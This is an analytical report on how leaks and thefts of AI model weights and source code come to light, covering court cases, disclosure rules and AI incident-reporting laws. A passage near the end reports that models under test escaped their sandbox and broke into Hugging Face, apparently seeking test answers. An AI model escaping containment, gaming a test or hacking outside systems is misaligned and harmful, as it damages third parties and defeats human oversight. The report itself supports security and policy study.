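The first argument was that "numbat" appears as the codename of an unreleased model in the leaked Claude Code source. Even if it does, tens of thousands of people had copies of that source by April, and any of them could have picked the name. The second was that the model's design matches what people would expect from Anthropic's next system, but a forger would aim for that too. The remaining arguments were that the file sizes add up and the compressed numbers decode correctly. Random numbers saved in the right format would also pass those tests. Burner22 answered only "Yes" when asked "Is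 this real?", and nothing on the list required knowledge that only someone inside Anthropic could have had.

According to the description, Anthropic's evaluation team compresses each version into a format called NVFP4 so that it can run on Trainium2 chips. This also looks odd, because Nvidia designed NVFP4 for its own processors and Trainium2 is an Amazon chip. The story could still be true, since software can convert between formats.

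The upload's size shouldn't count for much, though it may have impressed people, because size can be faked. The creator of another Hugging Face project, *vacuum-16t*, uploaded a "model" of 16.5 trillion parameters, all zero, as a joke about companies that boast of having the biggest model. Hugging Face calculates the number of parameters from the label at the start of each file without checking the contents, and its upload system sends identical blocks of data only once. The creator therefore had to send only about 692 kilobytes to produce a repository with a declared size of 8.25 terabytes. Zeros would be easy to spot, but the same trick would presumably work with one block of random numbers repeated many times.

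Download figures are no better a guide. Hugging Face showed 5,846 downloads of numbat in a month, but also 827 of the model made of zeros.

People may post a fake leak to spread malware, not just as a joke. Sina's *HuggingFace现山寨OpenAI模型项目，内含恶意木马* (2026) reports that the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious Hugging Face repository posing as an OpenAI project, apparently to trap developers. A fake leak from a leading company could attract victims in the same way. One of the loading methods that burner22 describes requires users to let the uploader's code run on their computers. Many honest projects with unusual designs require this too, so it is not evidence that numbat is malicious, but researchers take a risk when they run such code to check a claimed leak.

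Rejecting every anonymous upload would exclude real leaks such as miqu. But miqu was much easier to check, because enthusiasts could run it on a powerful home computer and compare its answers with those of Mistral's online service. By burner22's own estimate, just holding the numbat weights takes about 85 Trainium2 chips. The supposed original was also unreleased, so outsiders had nothing to compare the upload with. Fewer people can test a leaked model the more advanced it is, so the most important claims stay in doubt longest.

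The developer's reaction only sometimes shows whether a leak is real. Mensch's confirmation settled the miqu case, but Symantec's first statement in 2012 wrongly denied that hackers had its Norton code. A company may decline to comment on every hoax, so silence is a poor test. A careful compiler would keep numbat on the list but mark it "unconfirmed, probably false" and leave it out of the totals until someone produced better evidence. Real cases are so rare that counting numbat would have a large effect, raising the number of public weight leaks in the table from two to three and the number involving a current top model from zero to one.

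### Frontier weights

RAND defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. No confirmed public leak up to early December 2026 appears to involve weights that clearly meet this standard. Mensch described miqu as an old model. LLaMA is a borderline case. Meta reported that its largest version was competitive with the best models that other researchers had described, but OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak.

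An empty record is informative for public releases because they are almost always recorded. Five leading developers that kept their weights private from 2023 to 2026 give roughly 20 company-years. As in the previous section's example with 20 company-years, the upper limit is about 0.15 public leaks per company per year, or about 0.24 if LLaMA counts as a leak. The choice of five companies is somewhat arbitrary, and the limit does not apply to quiet theft.

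### From a Discord group to China

Some people infer unseen thefts from the ones they can see. When Fortune asked David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, about the Discord group, he said that if a random online forum had got access to Mythos, "it's already been breached by China". The reasoning is that a state can do anything amateurs can, so if amateurs have succeeded, the state must have too.

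This needs several further assumptions, and the first is that skill made the difference. RAND's ranking of attackers, from amateurs up to the most capable states, is sensible for technical skill. But the Discord group succeeded partly because one member already worked for a contractor, so it happened to have a way in on the first day. A Chinese intelligence service could recruit such a person or hack the contractor, and would probably do it well, but it would still have to find a way in.

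For China to have had access when Lindner spoke, its hackers must also have tried by then, and Mythos had been public for only a few weeks. China had an obvious interest in a model that was good at finding security flaws, so an attempt is easy to believe, but the amateurs' success is almost no evidence of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gave a 40% chance that Chinese hackers had tried by then, and a 50% chance that they would succeed if they did. The chance that they already had access would be 20%. News of the Discord group could reasonably raise the second number to 90%, which would make the overall chance 36%. However easy access was, the overall chance cannot exceed 40% unless the analyst also learns something about whether the hackers tried.

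It is also unclear what "breached" means here. The Discord group could use the model until Anthropic shut off the group's access. A state with the same access could ask Mythos for help with a cyberattack, but it could not copy the model, run it in secret or remove its safety training. For that it would need the weights, which a company can guard separately from customer accounts. The group exploited a weakness in a vendor's systems, which may be little evidence of how well Anthropic protects the weights.

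Lindner's stronger reason for worry was his estimate that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access to Mythos, which he thought made a leak nearly inevitable. That reasoning doesn't depend on the Discord group, and it applies to a spy at one of those companies as much as to a hobbyist. It supports the view that a determined state could get access to the model, but it doesn't show that any state had.

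The security reviews that the Financial Times reported in December are more relevant to the weights themselves. A company at level 3 on the RAND scale can keep out criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. But as Faisal notes, the company had written in its own August risk report that its current safeguards did not cover state attackers who exploit previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard.

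This makes it quite believable that China could steal frontier weights. Concluding that it has would require evidence of a theft, such as traces of an intruder in a company's systems, an intelligence finding, or an unauthorized copy of the model in use.

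## Criminal charges and lawsuits

Lists of public leaks omit thefts in which the thief keeps the material without publishing it. Prosecutors charge some of these thieves, and a trial can give a far more detailed account of the theft than a news report. But the cases that end in charges are not representative of such thefts.

### From a theft to an indictment

An indictment is a grand jury's formal accusation, which opens most serious federal cases in the United States. Before a theft leads to an indictment, someone has to discover it, investigators have to identify a suspect, and the victim has to cooperate. Prosecutors then need evidence they can show in court and have to think the case is worth bringing. If each of these five steps succeeded half the time, about 3 in 100 thefts would lead to charges. That figure is invented for illustration, and the real one must vary a lot between kinds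 of theft.

Cooperating with prosecutors can burden the victim. Its employees have to testify, and prosecutors have to prove that the information was secret, that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and that it was valuable because it was secret. The defence can dispute each point. Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, argued in a US court that its American supplier had not done enough to protect its source code, according to GBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018). A company with poor security is easier to steal from, has a weaker case, and has more reason to fear embarrassment at trial.

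An intelligence agency may know who stole a file because it has an informant or has hacked the thief's network. A 1980 law allows a judge to accept summaries in place of classified documents, but prosecutors may still have to drop a charge to protect a source. Prosecutors can also lose evidence for ordinary legal reasons. In the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, the judge excluded an FBI interview because the agents had not read him his rights, The Wire China reports.

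Prosecutors may decline a case even when the evidence is good. Under the policy in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Economic Espionage*, they consider the role of any foreign government, the economic harm, the type of secret, the deterrent value and whether the victim could sue instead. The law firm Quinn Emanuel said in 2014 that budgets and the complexity of such cases also matter.

These steps favour cases against insiders. An employer knows an employee's name and login history, and usually has an address that the police can visit. Investigators may have none of this information about a hacker working for a foreign government, and may be unable to arrest the hacker even when they know who it is. In 2014 a US grand jury indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, but China does not extradite its citizens.

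Insiders who take files to a new employer have little reason to publish them, so an estimate of the share of leaks that are published could easily be too low if it is based on criminal charges alone.

### Two offences

Congress created two offences in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, applies to a thief who means to benefit someone other than the owner and intends or knows that the theft will injure the owner. It carries up to 10 years in prison. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provision, section 1831, applies to a thief who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, a "foreign agent" or a "foreign instrumentality". It carries up to 15 years.

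An instrumentality is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or directs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four* quotes the congressional record to explain "substantially". A government's majority shareholding is not enough by itself, and a company can still qualify if the government holds only 10%. Prosecutors have to show that the government directs the company's activities in practice. If they can't, they can still charge the thief under section 1832.

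Computer logs can prove that someone copied files, but they rarely show whom the thief meant to help. To prove that intent, prosecutors need evidence of messages, payments or meetings with officials, and a careful intelligence service will leave little of it for the FBI to find. Prosecutors also need approval from the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division to bring charges under section 1831, while for section 1832 the department only urges them to consult specialists.

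The charge is therefore a poor guide to who benefited. The Chinese government partly owned Sinovel, according to GBH, but the jury convicted the company of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud, with no finding of economic espionage. Prosecutors do sometimes prove economic espionage, which is harder. In a July 2020 speech, FBI director Christopher Wray cited the recent conviction of Hao Zhang for that offence over stolen wireless technology. But a count of thefts for foreign states based on convictions under section 1831, the economic espionage statute, will miss cases where prosecutors could prove only the theft.

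### How Google found out about Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google account on 21 May 2022. That month he had also spoken to the chairman of a Beijing start-up, Rongshu, which soon offered him a job as chief technology officer. He kept uploading files until 2 May 2023, for a total of more than 500.

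He pasted the material into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. According to The Wire China, a member of Google's security team testified that this removed the authors' names and folder details that the monitoring software used. The company's software was also tracking six million uploads and downloads a day.

Google first became suspicious after 2 December 2023, when Ding uploaded another 66 files. Some contained information about employees, and security staff worried that he might be about to change jobs and recruit colleagues. An investigator called him on 8 December, while he was in China raising money for his own start-up. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted the files, and the investigator closed the case.

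About three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had pitched his start-up to investors in Beijing on 24 November. That person's identity is not publicly known. Google then searched his network history and, around 29 December, found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they began. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

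If Ding had not appeared on stage, the theft would probably have stayed hidden. Google had already investigated him once without finding the main set of files. It might still have found them by checking his records again when he resigned, or after he tried to open documents he had no permission to see. But within two weeks he would have been in China, and putting him on trial after a later discovery would have been much harder.

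Google had other chances to catch Ding. The indictment describes a system that should raise an alert when an employee's badge and laptop appear to be in different places. Ding had a colleague scan his badge in California while he was in China, and Google failed to flag the mismatch. Like Symantec after its 2006 break-in, Google held the evidence for a long time before anything prompted it to look.

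Ding needed investors, so he had to advertise what he could build. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks such cases, told The Wire China that other thieves had behaved in similar ways, "but not quite as blatantly". An intelligence service or an established company could have used the same files without pitching to anyone.

### The verdict, and what Ding did with the files

On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google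 engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The prosecution did have some evidence involving the Chinese state. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* mentions Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and his plans to help two state-controlled bodies. But he applied in late 2023, months after the main uploads ended. This may be why the judge found, in the words of Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), that the evidence didn't establish the required intent "during the relevant period". A list compiled between January and August 2026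 would have included the case as proven theft for a foreign state, but it should now be classified as theft by an insider, unless an appeal reverses the judge's finding.

The case is also hard to classify because Ding took notes, screenshots and design specifications for chips and software. These files revealed a lot about how Google trains AI models, but they were not model weights, and the charges do not describe them as source code. A strict count of code and weight thefts would therefore exclude the best-documented recent theft from an AI company.

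It is also unclear whether he used the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the alleged trade secrets to anyone, or that he opened the notes after uploading them. His lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Prosecutors answered that he had told investors he could copy and modify Google's technology. He never published the files, so the case counts as a theft that stayed private, but calling it "private use" may overstate what happened. If other thieves also do nothing with what they take, there will be more private thefts than thefts that harmed the victim.

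### How AMSC found its code in Sinovel's turbines

American Superconductor (AMSC) sold Sinovel the electronics and software that controlled its wind turbines. Sinovel accounted for more than two-thirds of AMSC's revenue. On 7 March 2011 Dejan Karabasevic, a senior engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, secretly downloaded source code from a company computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group for Theft*. Later that month Sinovel began refusing AMSC's shipments, and AMSC did not know why.

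*China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies* (Riley and Vance, 2012) recounts how AMSC discovered the theft by chance. AMSC had been testing new software on a Sinovel turbine in the Gobi Desert. The software was supposed to shut the turbine down when the test period ended, but the blades kept turning. In June, three AMSC technicians climbed the turbine to investigate what they thought was a malfunction. They copied its software and sent it to colleagues in Austria, who recognised a stolen version of AMSC's program and concluded that Sinovel had the source code.

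AMSC then had to find the thief. Investigators learned from logs that someone had loaded the altered software onto the turbine on 2 June and 10 June. Two of the three suspects at the Austrian office were not in China on those days. The third, Karabasevic, had given notice in March but still had a company email account and had been reading his messages on computers at Sinovel's sites. His laptop contained hundreds of messages to and from Sinovel employees about the code, one of which included the source code. He confessed to the Austrian police and received a one-year jail sentence that September.

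The American case took much longer. Prosecutors charged Sinovel, Karabasevic and two Sinovel employees in June 2013, and a jury convicted the company in January 2018, almost seven years after the theft. The court imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million, and Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Sinovel had also installed the stolen software in turbines in Massachusetts, and the builders and operators of those turbines cooperated with the investigation.

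Sinovel could have avoided that discovery by keeping the stolen software off a turbine that AMSC was using for tests, but it might not have escaped detection for long. AMSC said in a Chinese court filing that its code was in more than 1,000 turbines by July, and it had a strong reason to investigate a customer that had suddenly stopped buying. Outsiders have many chances to examine stolen code in a product, but almost none to examine a stolen AI model that a government runs in its own data centre.

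The investigation also uncovered what looks like an earlier theft. In July AMSC's investigators opened a second Sinovel turbine and found a replacement part running AMSC software. According to Riley and Vance, Sinovel had obtained that software the previous year and decrypted it itself. AMSC had been fairly sure that nobody at Sinovel could break its encryption, and it might never have learned that it was wrong if the first turbine had shut down as planned.

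### Investigations and arrests

In February 2020 FBI Director Christopher Wray said that the bureau had about a thousand investigations into attempted theft of US technology by China (Wray, in *FBI Director Christopher Wray's Opening Remarks*). At the same conference the FBI's counterintelligence chief reported 24 arrests in China-related cases in 2019 and 19 in 2020 up to that point, according to The Independent (2020).

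The thousand is the number of investigations open at one time, while the 24 is the number of arrests per year, so the ratio of 2.4% is not the share of investigations that lead to an arrest. If the number of open investigations were steady and each lasted two years on average, about 500 would end every year, and 24 arrests would be about 5% of them. If each lasted five years, 200 would end every year and the figure would be 12%. These durations are only examples, but the Sinovel case shows that two years can pass between discovering a theft and charging anyone.

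The figures also cover different things. The arrests include China-related cases that had nothing to do with stolen technology. They leave out companies, which can't be arrested, and people abroad who are charged but never arrested. In February 2020 officials expected many of the thousand investigations to produce charges later that year, VOA reported, so the arrests to that point may have understated the eventual number.

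By July 2020 Wray was describing more than a thousand investigations into actual and attempted technology theft, plus more than a thousand other counterintelligence investigations related to China. In early 2022 he spoke of over 2,000 investigations into Chinese government attempts to steal "our information or technology", as the South China Morning Post reported. Part of the apparent doubling in technology theft cases may come from a broader description, because the two groups in his July 2020 speech already added up to more than 2,000.

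In the same 2022 speech, Wray used the tally of investigations to support his claim that no country was a broader threat to American ideas and innovation than China. He may well have been right, but the tally depends partly on where the FBI looks.

None of these totals can serve as the missing denominator, or even as a minimum for it. An investigation may rest on a mistaken suspicion, and the totals also include failed attempts and every kind of technology, from farming to wireless devices. A count of confirmed thefts of source code or model weights could lower the ceiling on the public share, but these figures don't include such a count.

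### When charges overcount

Some thefts never lead to charges, but charges can also allege thefts that did not happen or overstate the seriousness of those that did. The best-known examples come from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. The Wire China describes the programme's prosecutions of US academics of Chinese origin as mostly failures.

In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, of fraud and false statements over his links to a Chinese university. Four months later prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom they had accused of hiding Chinese ties in a grant application. Both cases were part of the China Initiative, but neither man was charged with stealing anything. A researcher using the initiative's cases to count technology thefts would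 have been wrong to include these two even if both men had been guilty.

An acquittal doesn't always mean there was no theft. A jury may decide that someone else took the files, or that they contained no trade secrets. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but he upheld the theft convictions. A useful list would record separately whether a theft took place, who committed it and whom it was meant to benefit, with each entry updated after a verdict or appeal.

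Overcounting matters less than undercounting for the total, but it could matter more for particular groups. If 2 of 10 charged cases turned out to be false, the number of known thefts would fall by a fifth, while including hidden thefts could multiply it several times. If a researcher had attributed only three cases to a foreign state and both false cases were among them, the count for that group would fall by two-thirds.

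The number of insiders charged can also rise because prosecutors pursue more cases, even if theft has not increased. Farella Braun + Martel's *3 Trends in Criminal Trade Secret Prosecution* describes a growing willingness to prosecute trade-secret cases that involve no foreign country or national security concern.

### Civil suits

Victims can also sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* explains. A company that sues doesn't need to persuade a prosecutor to act, and it has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not. Civil suits should therefore include some thefts that criminal charges miss.

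AI companies have begun to sue over the alleged theft of confidential information. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging a wider effort to obtain xAI's secrets by hiring its staff. OpenAI denied this. Such complaints show how a company came to suspect a departing employee, but they give only the account of a competitor that stands to gain from winning. Researchers should record the claims as allegations until a court rules on them or the defendant admits them.

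A lawsuit can sometimes uncover private use that the victim could not have seen from outside. US courts can order a defendant to hand over internal messages or let experts inspect its source code. But the victim must already suspect someone in particular, and suing a foreign intelligence service is rarely practical. Many disputes end in a private settlement before a judge decides whether anyone stole anything.

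Court records may not be open to researchers either. AMSC filed four complaints against Sinovel in China, but the courts did not release the documents, so Riley and Vance could not read Sinovel's counterclaims. With the criminal cases in Austria and the United States, there were at least six legal proceedings over what was mainly one theft. Counting proceedings would therefore overstate the number of thefts, which was one, or two if the software that Sinovel had decrypted earlier is included.

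### What a charge can establish

A criminal trial is good at establishing how and when someone stole something. The defence can challenge the logs and question the witnesses, so we can be fairly confident about when Ding uploaded files and how he got around Google's software. The scale of a theft is less certain. In Ding's case, prosecutors first described more than 500 files, and later more than 1,200 documents containing 105 alleged trade secrets.

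How each theft was discovered may be the most useful detail for judging which thefts a count misses. Google learned the extent of Ding's copying from an outside tip, and AMSC learned of its loss from a turbine that failed to stop. If monitoring caught most thefts by employees, we would expect most cases to begin with an alert from the victim's own systems. Two well-known cases are too few to test this, but a researcher could use court files to record how many more began.

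Even a complete set of court files would not show how often such thefts happen. An employee who copied files as Ding did, but never pitched to investors, would probably not appear in them.

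## Breach disclosures by companies

Company disclosures reveal some thefts that would never reach a court, including some by foreign governments, because a company can disclose a theft without a suspect or a prosecution. But companies seldom disclose thefts voluntarily, so the ones they disclose depend heavily on what the law requires them to report.

### What the law makes companies report

Most breach laws cover personal data. Every US state requires companies to tell people when an intruder has obtained certain details about them, such as a name and Social Security number. The EU gives a company 72 hours to notify a regulator of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Source code normally contains no personal data. Model weights can hold traces of it from training, but a company could easily conclude that stealing the weights doesn't trigger these laws.

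Intruders often take several things at once, and a disclosure may cover only some of them. If a thief copied a company's customer database and source code, the company would have to tell the customers about the database but could leave out the code. A researcher who relied on that disclosure would record only a theft of personal data.

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted a rule requiring companies with US-listed shares to report any "material" cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. According to Uinat's *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*, the company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and actual or likely material impact. The rule covers more than personal data, so it can apply to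 stolen code or weights.

The company has four business days to file after it decides the incident is material, not after it finds the intruder, according to LexBlog. The SEC expects companies to decide without unreasonable delay, but working out what a skilled intruder stole can take weeks.

Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A small software firm that lost the source code of its only product would probably have to report it. A company as large as Google might decide that investors would not care about the theft of one research model, even if that model could do serious harm if misused. Private companies don't have to file. OpenAI was private when a hacker got into its messaging system in 2023, and the rule had not yet taken effect.

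### F5's stolen source code

F5, a Seattle company, makes BIG-IP, a line of products that manage and protect traffic to large organisations' websites and applications. On 15 October 2025 it disclosed that a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" had broken into its systems and taken files. Some contained portions of BIG-IP's source code, and some described flaws in the products that F5 was still fixing. F5 reported in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that it had learned of the intrusion on 9 August, 67 days before the disclosure.

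A Justice Department decision accounts for part of that gap. Under the SEC's rule, the Attorney General can postpone a filing that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. F5 wrote that the department had determined on 12 September that a delay was warranted, but it did not say who had requested it. CyberInsider's *F5 says nation-state actor breached BIG-IP development environment* reports that the department approved the delay because of national security concerns.

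By 12 September F5 had known about the intruder for 34 days. It did not disclose the date on which it judged the breach material, which started the four business days it had to file. The rule allows a first delay of up to 30 days from the date the filing was due. If F5 got one full delay and filed on the last permitted day, its original deadline was 15 September, and it would have judged the breach material on 9 September, a month after discovering it. This is only a guess, since the department may have allowed a shorter delay or extended the first one.

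F5 also left out which country it suspected, when the intruder first got in, and how much of the code was in the stolen files. The rule does not ask companies to name an attacker, and it lets them omit technical details that would hinder their response. Others soon reported some of the missing details. Bloomberg's sources blamed hackers from China, although Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to TechRepublic's *F5 Hit by 'Nation-State' Cyberattack*. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *F5 security incident* reported an attribution to a China-based espionage group that had been inside for more than a year. F5 itself had referred only to "long-term, persistent access", so a researcher could not have calculated the dwell time, meaning the time between an intruder's entry and discovery, from the filing alone.

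F5's reassurances also warrant caution. The company wrote that it had no evidence that the intruder had reached the source code of NGINX, another of its products, or altered any F5 code. Outside security firms reviewed the finding about altered code and agreed. But investigators can examine only the logs that still exist, and some may be gone if an intruder stayed for more than a year. A count can reasonably list the BIG-IP theft as confirmed and omit the NGINX code, though the omission could be wrong.

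On 1 October 2025, F5, the Justice Department and several security firms knew that source code had been stolen from F5, but the public did not. The government had decided to keep the theft quiet for a while, so a researcher compiling a list that day would have missed it. Two weeks later, the researcher could have added it as a private theft by a state-linked intruder, one of the hardest kinds to find.

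The SEC's rule may not fully explain why F5 disclosed its breach. F5 also needed its customers to quickly install security updates, which it released as part of its October announcements. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of 'Catastrophic' Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reports that cybersecurity agencies in the US and UK issued alerts. The US agency ordered federal departments to apply the updates by 22 October, according to CybersecAsia's *Source code of major enterprise software stolen in prolonged breach* (2025). An AI developer whose weights were stolen would have no such update to release, and its customers could do little to protect themselves from the stolen copy, so it would have less reason to tell them.

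### When AI developers must report stolen weights

California and New York have laws specifically about advanced AI, and the EU has a code of practice. All three mention stolen weights, but the two state laws set a condition that excludes most thefts.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration (copying them out of the developer's systems), as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

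If a foreign government copied a developer's best model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft to California, even if it knew who was responsible. It would have to report only after discovering that someone had been hurt as a result, and the government would try to hide any such connection. A separate category covers harm from catastrophes, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help. That category also applies only after the harm has happened, and theft of the model file is not one of the listed catastrophes.

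The law exempts the reports from California's public records act, so the public can't see them. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. It must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law doesn't require a separate figure for weights, so a total of three could mean three thefts, three models that deceived their developers, or a mixture. A total of zero would show only that the office had reviewed no incident that met the law's definition, not that nobody had stolen any weights.

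New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the governor signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), was much broader than the one taking effect. It covered theft, accidental release, unauthorised access and "escape" of a model's weights. The event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but the harm did not have to occur. A developer could have disputed whether a particular theft met that test, though it would be hard to claim that a hostile government with a copy of a frontier model posed no added risk.

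The governor had already negotiated changes with lawmakers, who amended the law in 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts. The clause about weights in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is identical to California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or having good reason to believe so. The reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which must withhold them from public records requests but publish anonymised totals each year from 2028. The original law required no totals. The amendments therefore added a yearly count but excluded most of the weight thefts that could have appeared in it.

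The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring companies to report thefts that would otherwise go undisclosed. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, including a "serious cybersecurity breach" such as the exfiltration of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. The first report is due within five days. The glossary defines exfiltration as access to weights or their transfer from secure storage, whether by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. The report must also include the incident's start and end dates, so the AI Office could learn how long an intruder went unnoticed.

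It is unclear whether the code covers an ordinary model theft. Its glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions. *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the European Commission's draft guidelines, shows that the act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A developer could argue that secretly copying a model causes none of these. The AI Office could answer that the theft of a model worth billions seriously harms the developer's property.

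The wording of the deadlines is also a problem. They apply when a model's "involvement" led to the breach, which fits a model that copies itself out better than a thief who copies a file. The drafters probably meant to include thieves, since the glossary mentions unauthorised actors. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered. It is also doubtful that the code would have covered the miqu leak, in which a customer's employee released a copy that Mistral had already handed over.

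Signing the code is voluntary, and developers may comply with the act in other ways (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). The Commission's power to enforce these parts of the act began only on 2 August 2026. The act requires officials to treat what developers send them as confidential (European Union, 2024), and the code does not provide for published totals.

| Rule | Losses it covers | Must harm come first? | Deadline | Who gets the report | Published totals |
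|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | Material incidents at listed companies | No | Four business days after the company judges it material | Everyone | Each filing is public |
| California SB 53 | Access to, changes to or copying of frontier weights | Yes, death or injury | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly from 2027, anonymised |
| New York, as signed in 2025 | Theft, accidental release or escape of frontier weights | No, but the event must show increased risk | 72 hours | Attorney general and a state security division | None required |
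| New York, as amended | Same as California | Yes, death or injury | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly from 2028, anonymised |
| EU code | Unauthorised access to or transfer of weights | Probably not | Five days | AI Office | None required |

Little of this information would reach a researcher. Suppose that in one year thieves copied the weights of ten frontier models, the developers noticed four of the thefts, and nobody traced any injury to the thefts. California and New York would receive no mandatory reports. The EU's AI Office might receive four if all the developers had signed the code and read it broadly, but it would not have to publish a number. No rule in the table would put any of the ten thefts in the public record unless one of the victims was a listed company that considered its loss material.

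The reporting duties in California and New York fall on whoever trained the model. A company that only hosts other people's models, as Fireworks AI does for its customers, would have no duty under either law to report stolen weights, even if someone died as a result. The developer would have to report the theft but might not know about a break-in at the host.

### An incident outside California's law

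In July 2026 an incident at OpenAI tested the California law, although no weights were stolen. OpenAI was measuring several of its models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the isolated test system, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and disclosed its role on 21 July.

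According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law did not require OpenAI to report the escape to the state. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is serious harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in losses.

The law excludes tests only from its category for models that deceive their developers, and only if the developer designed the test to bring out that behaviour. KQED therefore slightly overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The category for loss of control has no exception for tests, but it requires a death or an injury. New York's original wording would have been more likely to cover the incident, because it included models that act on their own in ways no user requested.

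Hugging Face noticed the break-in and published what it had seen, so the incident would have become known even if OpenAI had kept quiet. But when a thief copies weights, the developer may be the only organisation that could notice.

KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers had not, but they may have had undisclosed failures. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that more work remains.

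### Thefts and intrusions disclosed late

Before the AI laws and the SEC's rule took effect, companies could keep an intrusion secret for years. Three of the cases below date from that period, and the F5 case came after the SEC's rule.

| Company | When it noticed the intrusion | When the public learned the main facts | Who revealed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | 2006 | January 2012 | Hackers with the stolen code |
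| NXP | January 2020 | November 2023 | A newspaper |
| OpenAI | By April 2023 | July 2024 | A newspaper |
| F5 | August 2025 | October 2025 | The company |

In November 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Chimera, a hacking group that researchers have linked to China, had been inside the network of NXP, a large Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 until early 2020. The hackers had reportedly taken intellectual property, including chip designs. NXP had already mentioned in its annual report for 2019 that it had become aware in January 2020 of a compromise of some of its systems, and that it did not believe the business had suffered material damage. It did not disclose in that report who the hackers were, how long they had stayed or what they had taken.

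It is hard to tell how serious NXP's loss was from its judgement that it had suffered no material damage. A company can still use a chip design after it is stolen, and a competitor might need years to make use of it. The harm to the business could therefore be small when the company has to assess it and large later. Stolen source code and weights can also cause delayed harm, which is a weakness in any rule that depends on a company's early estimate of the damage.

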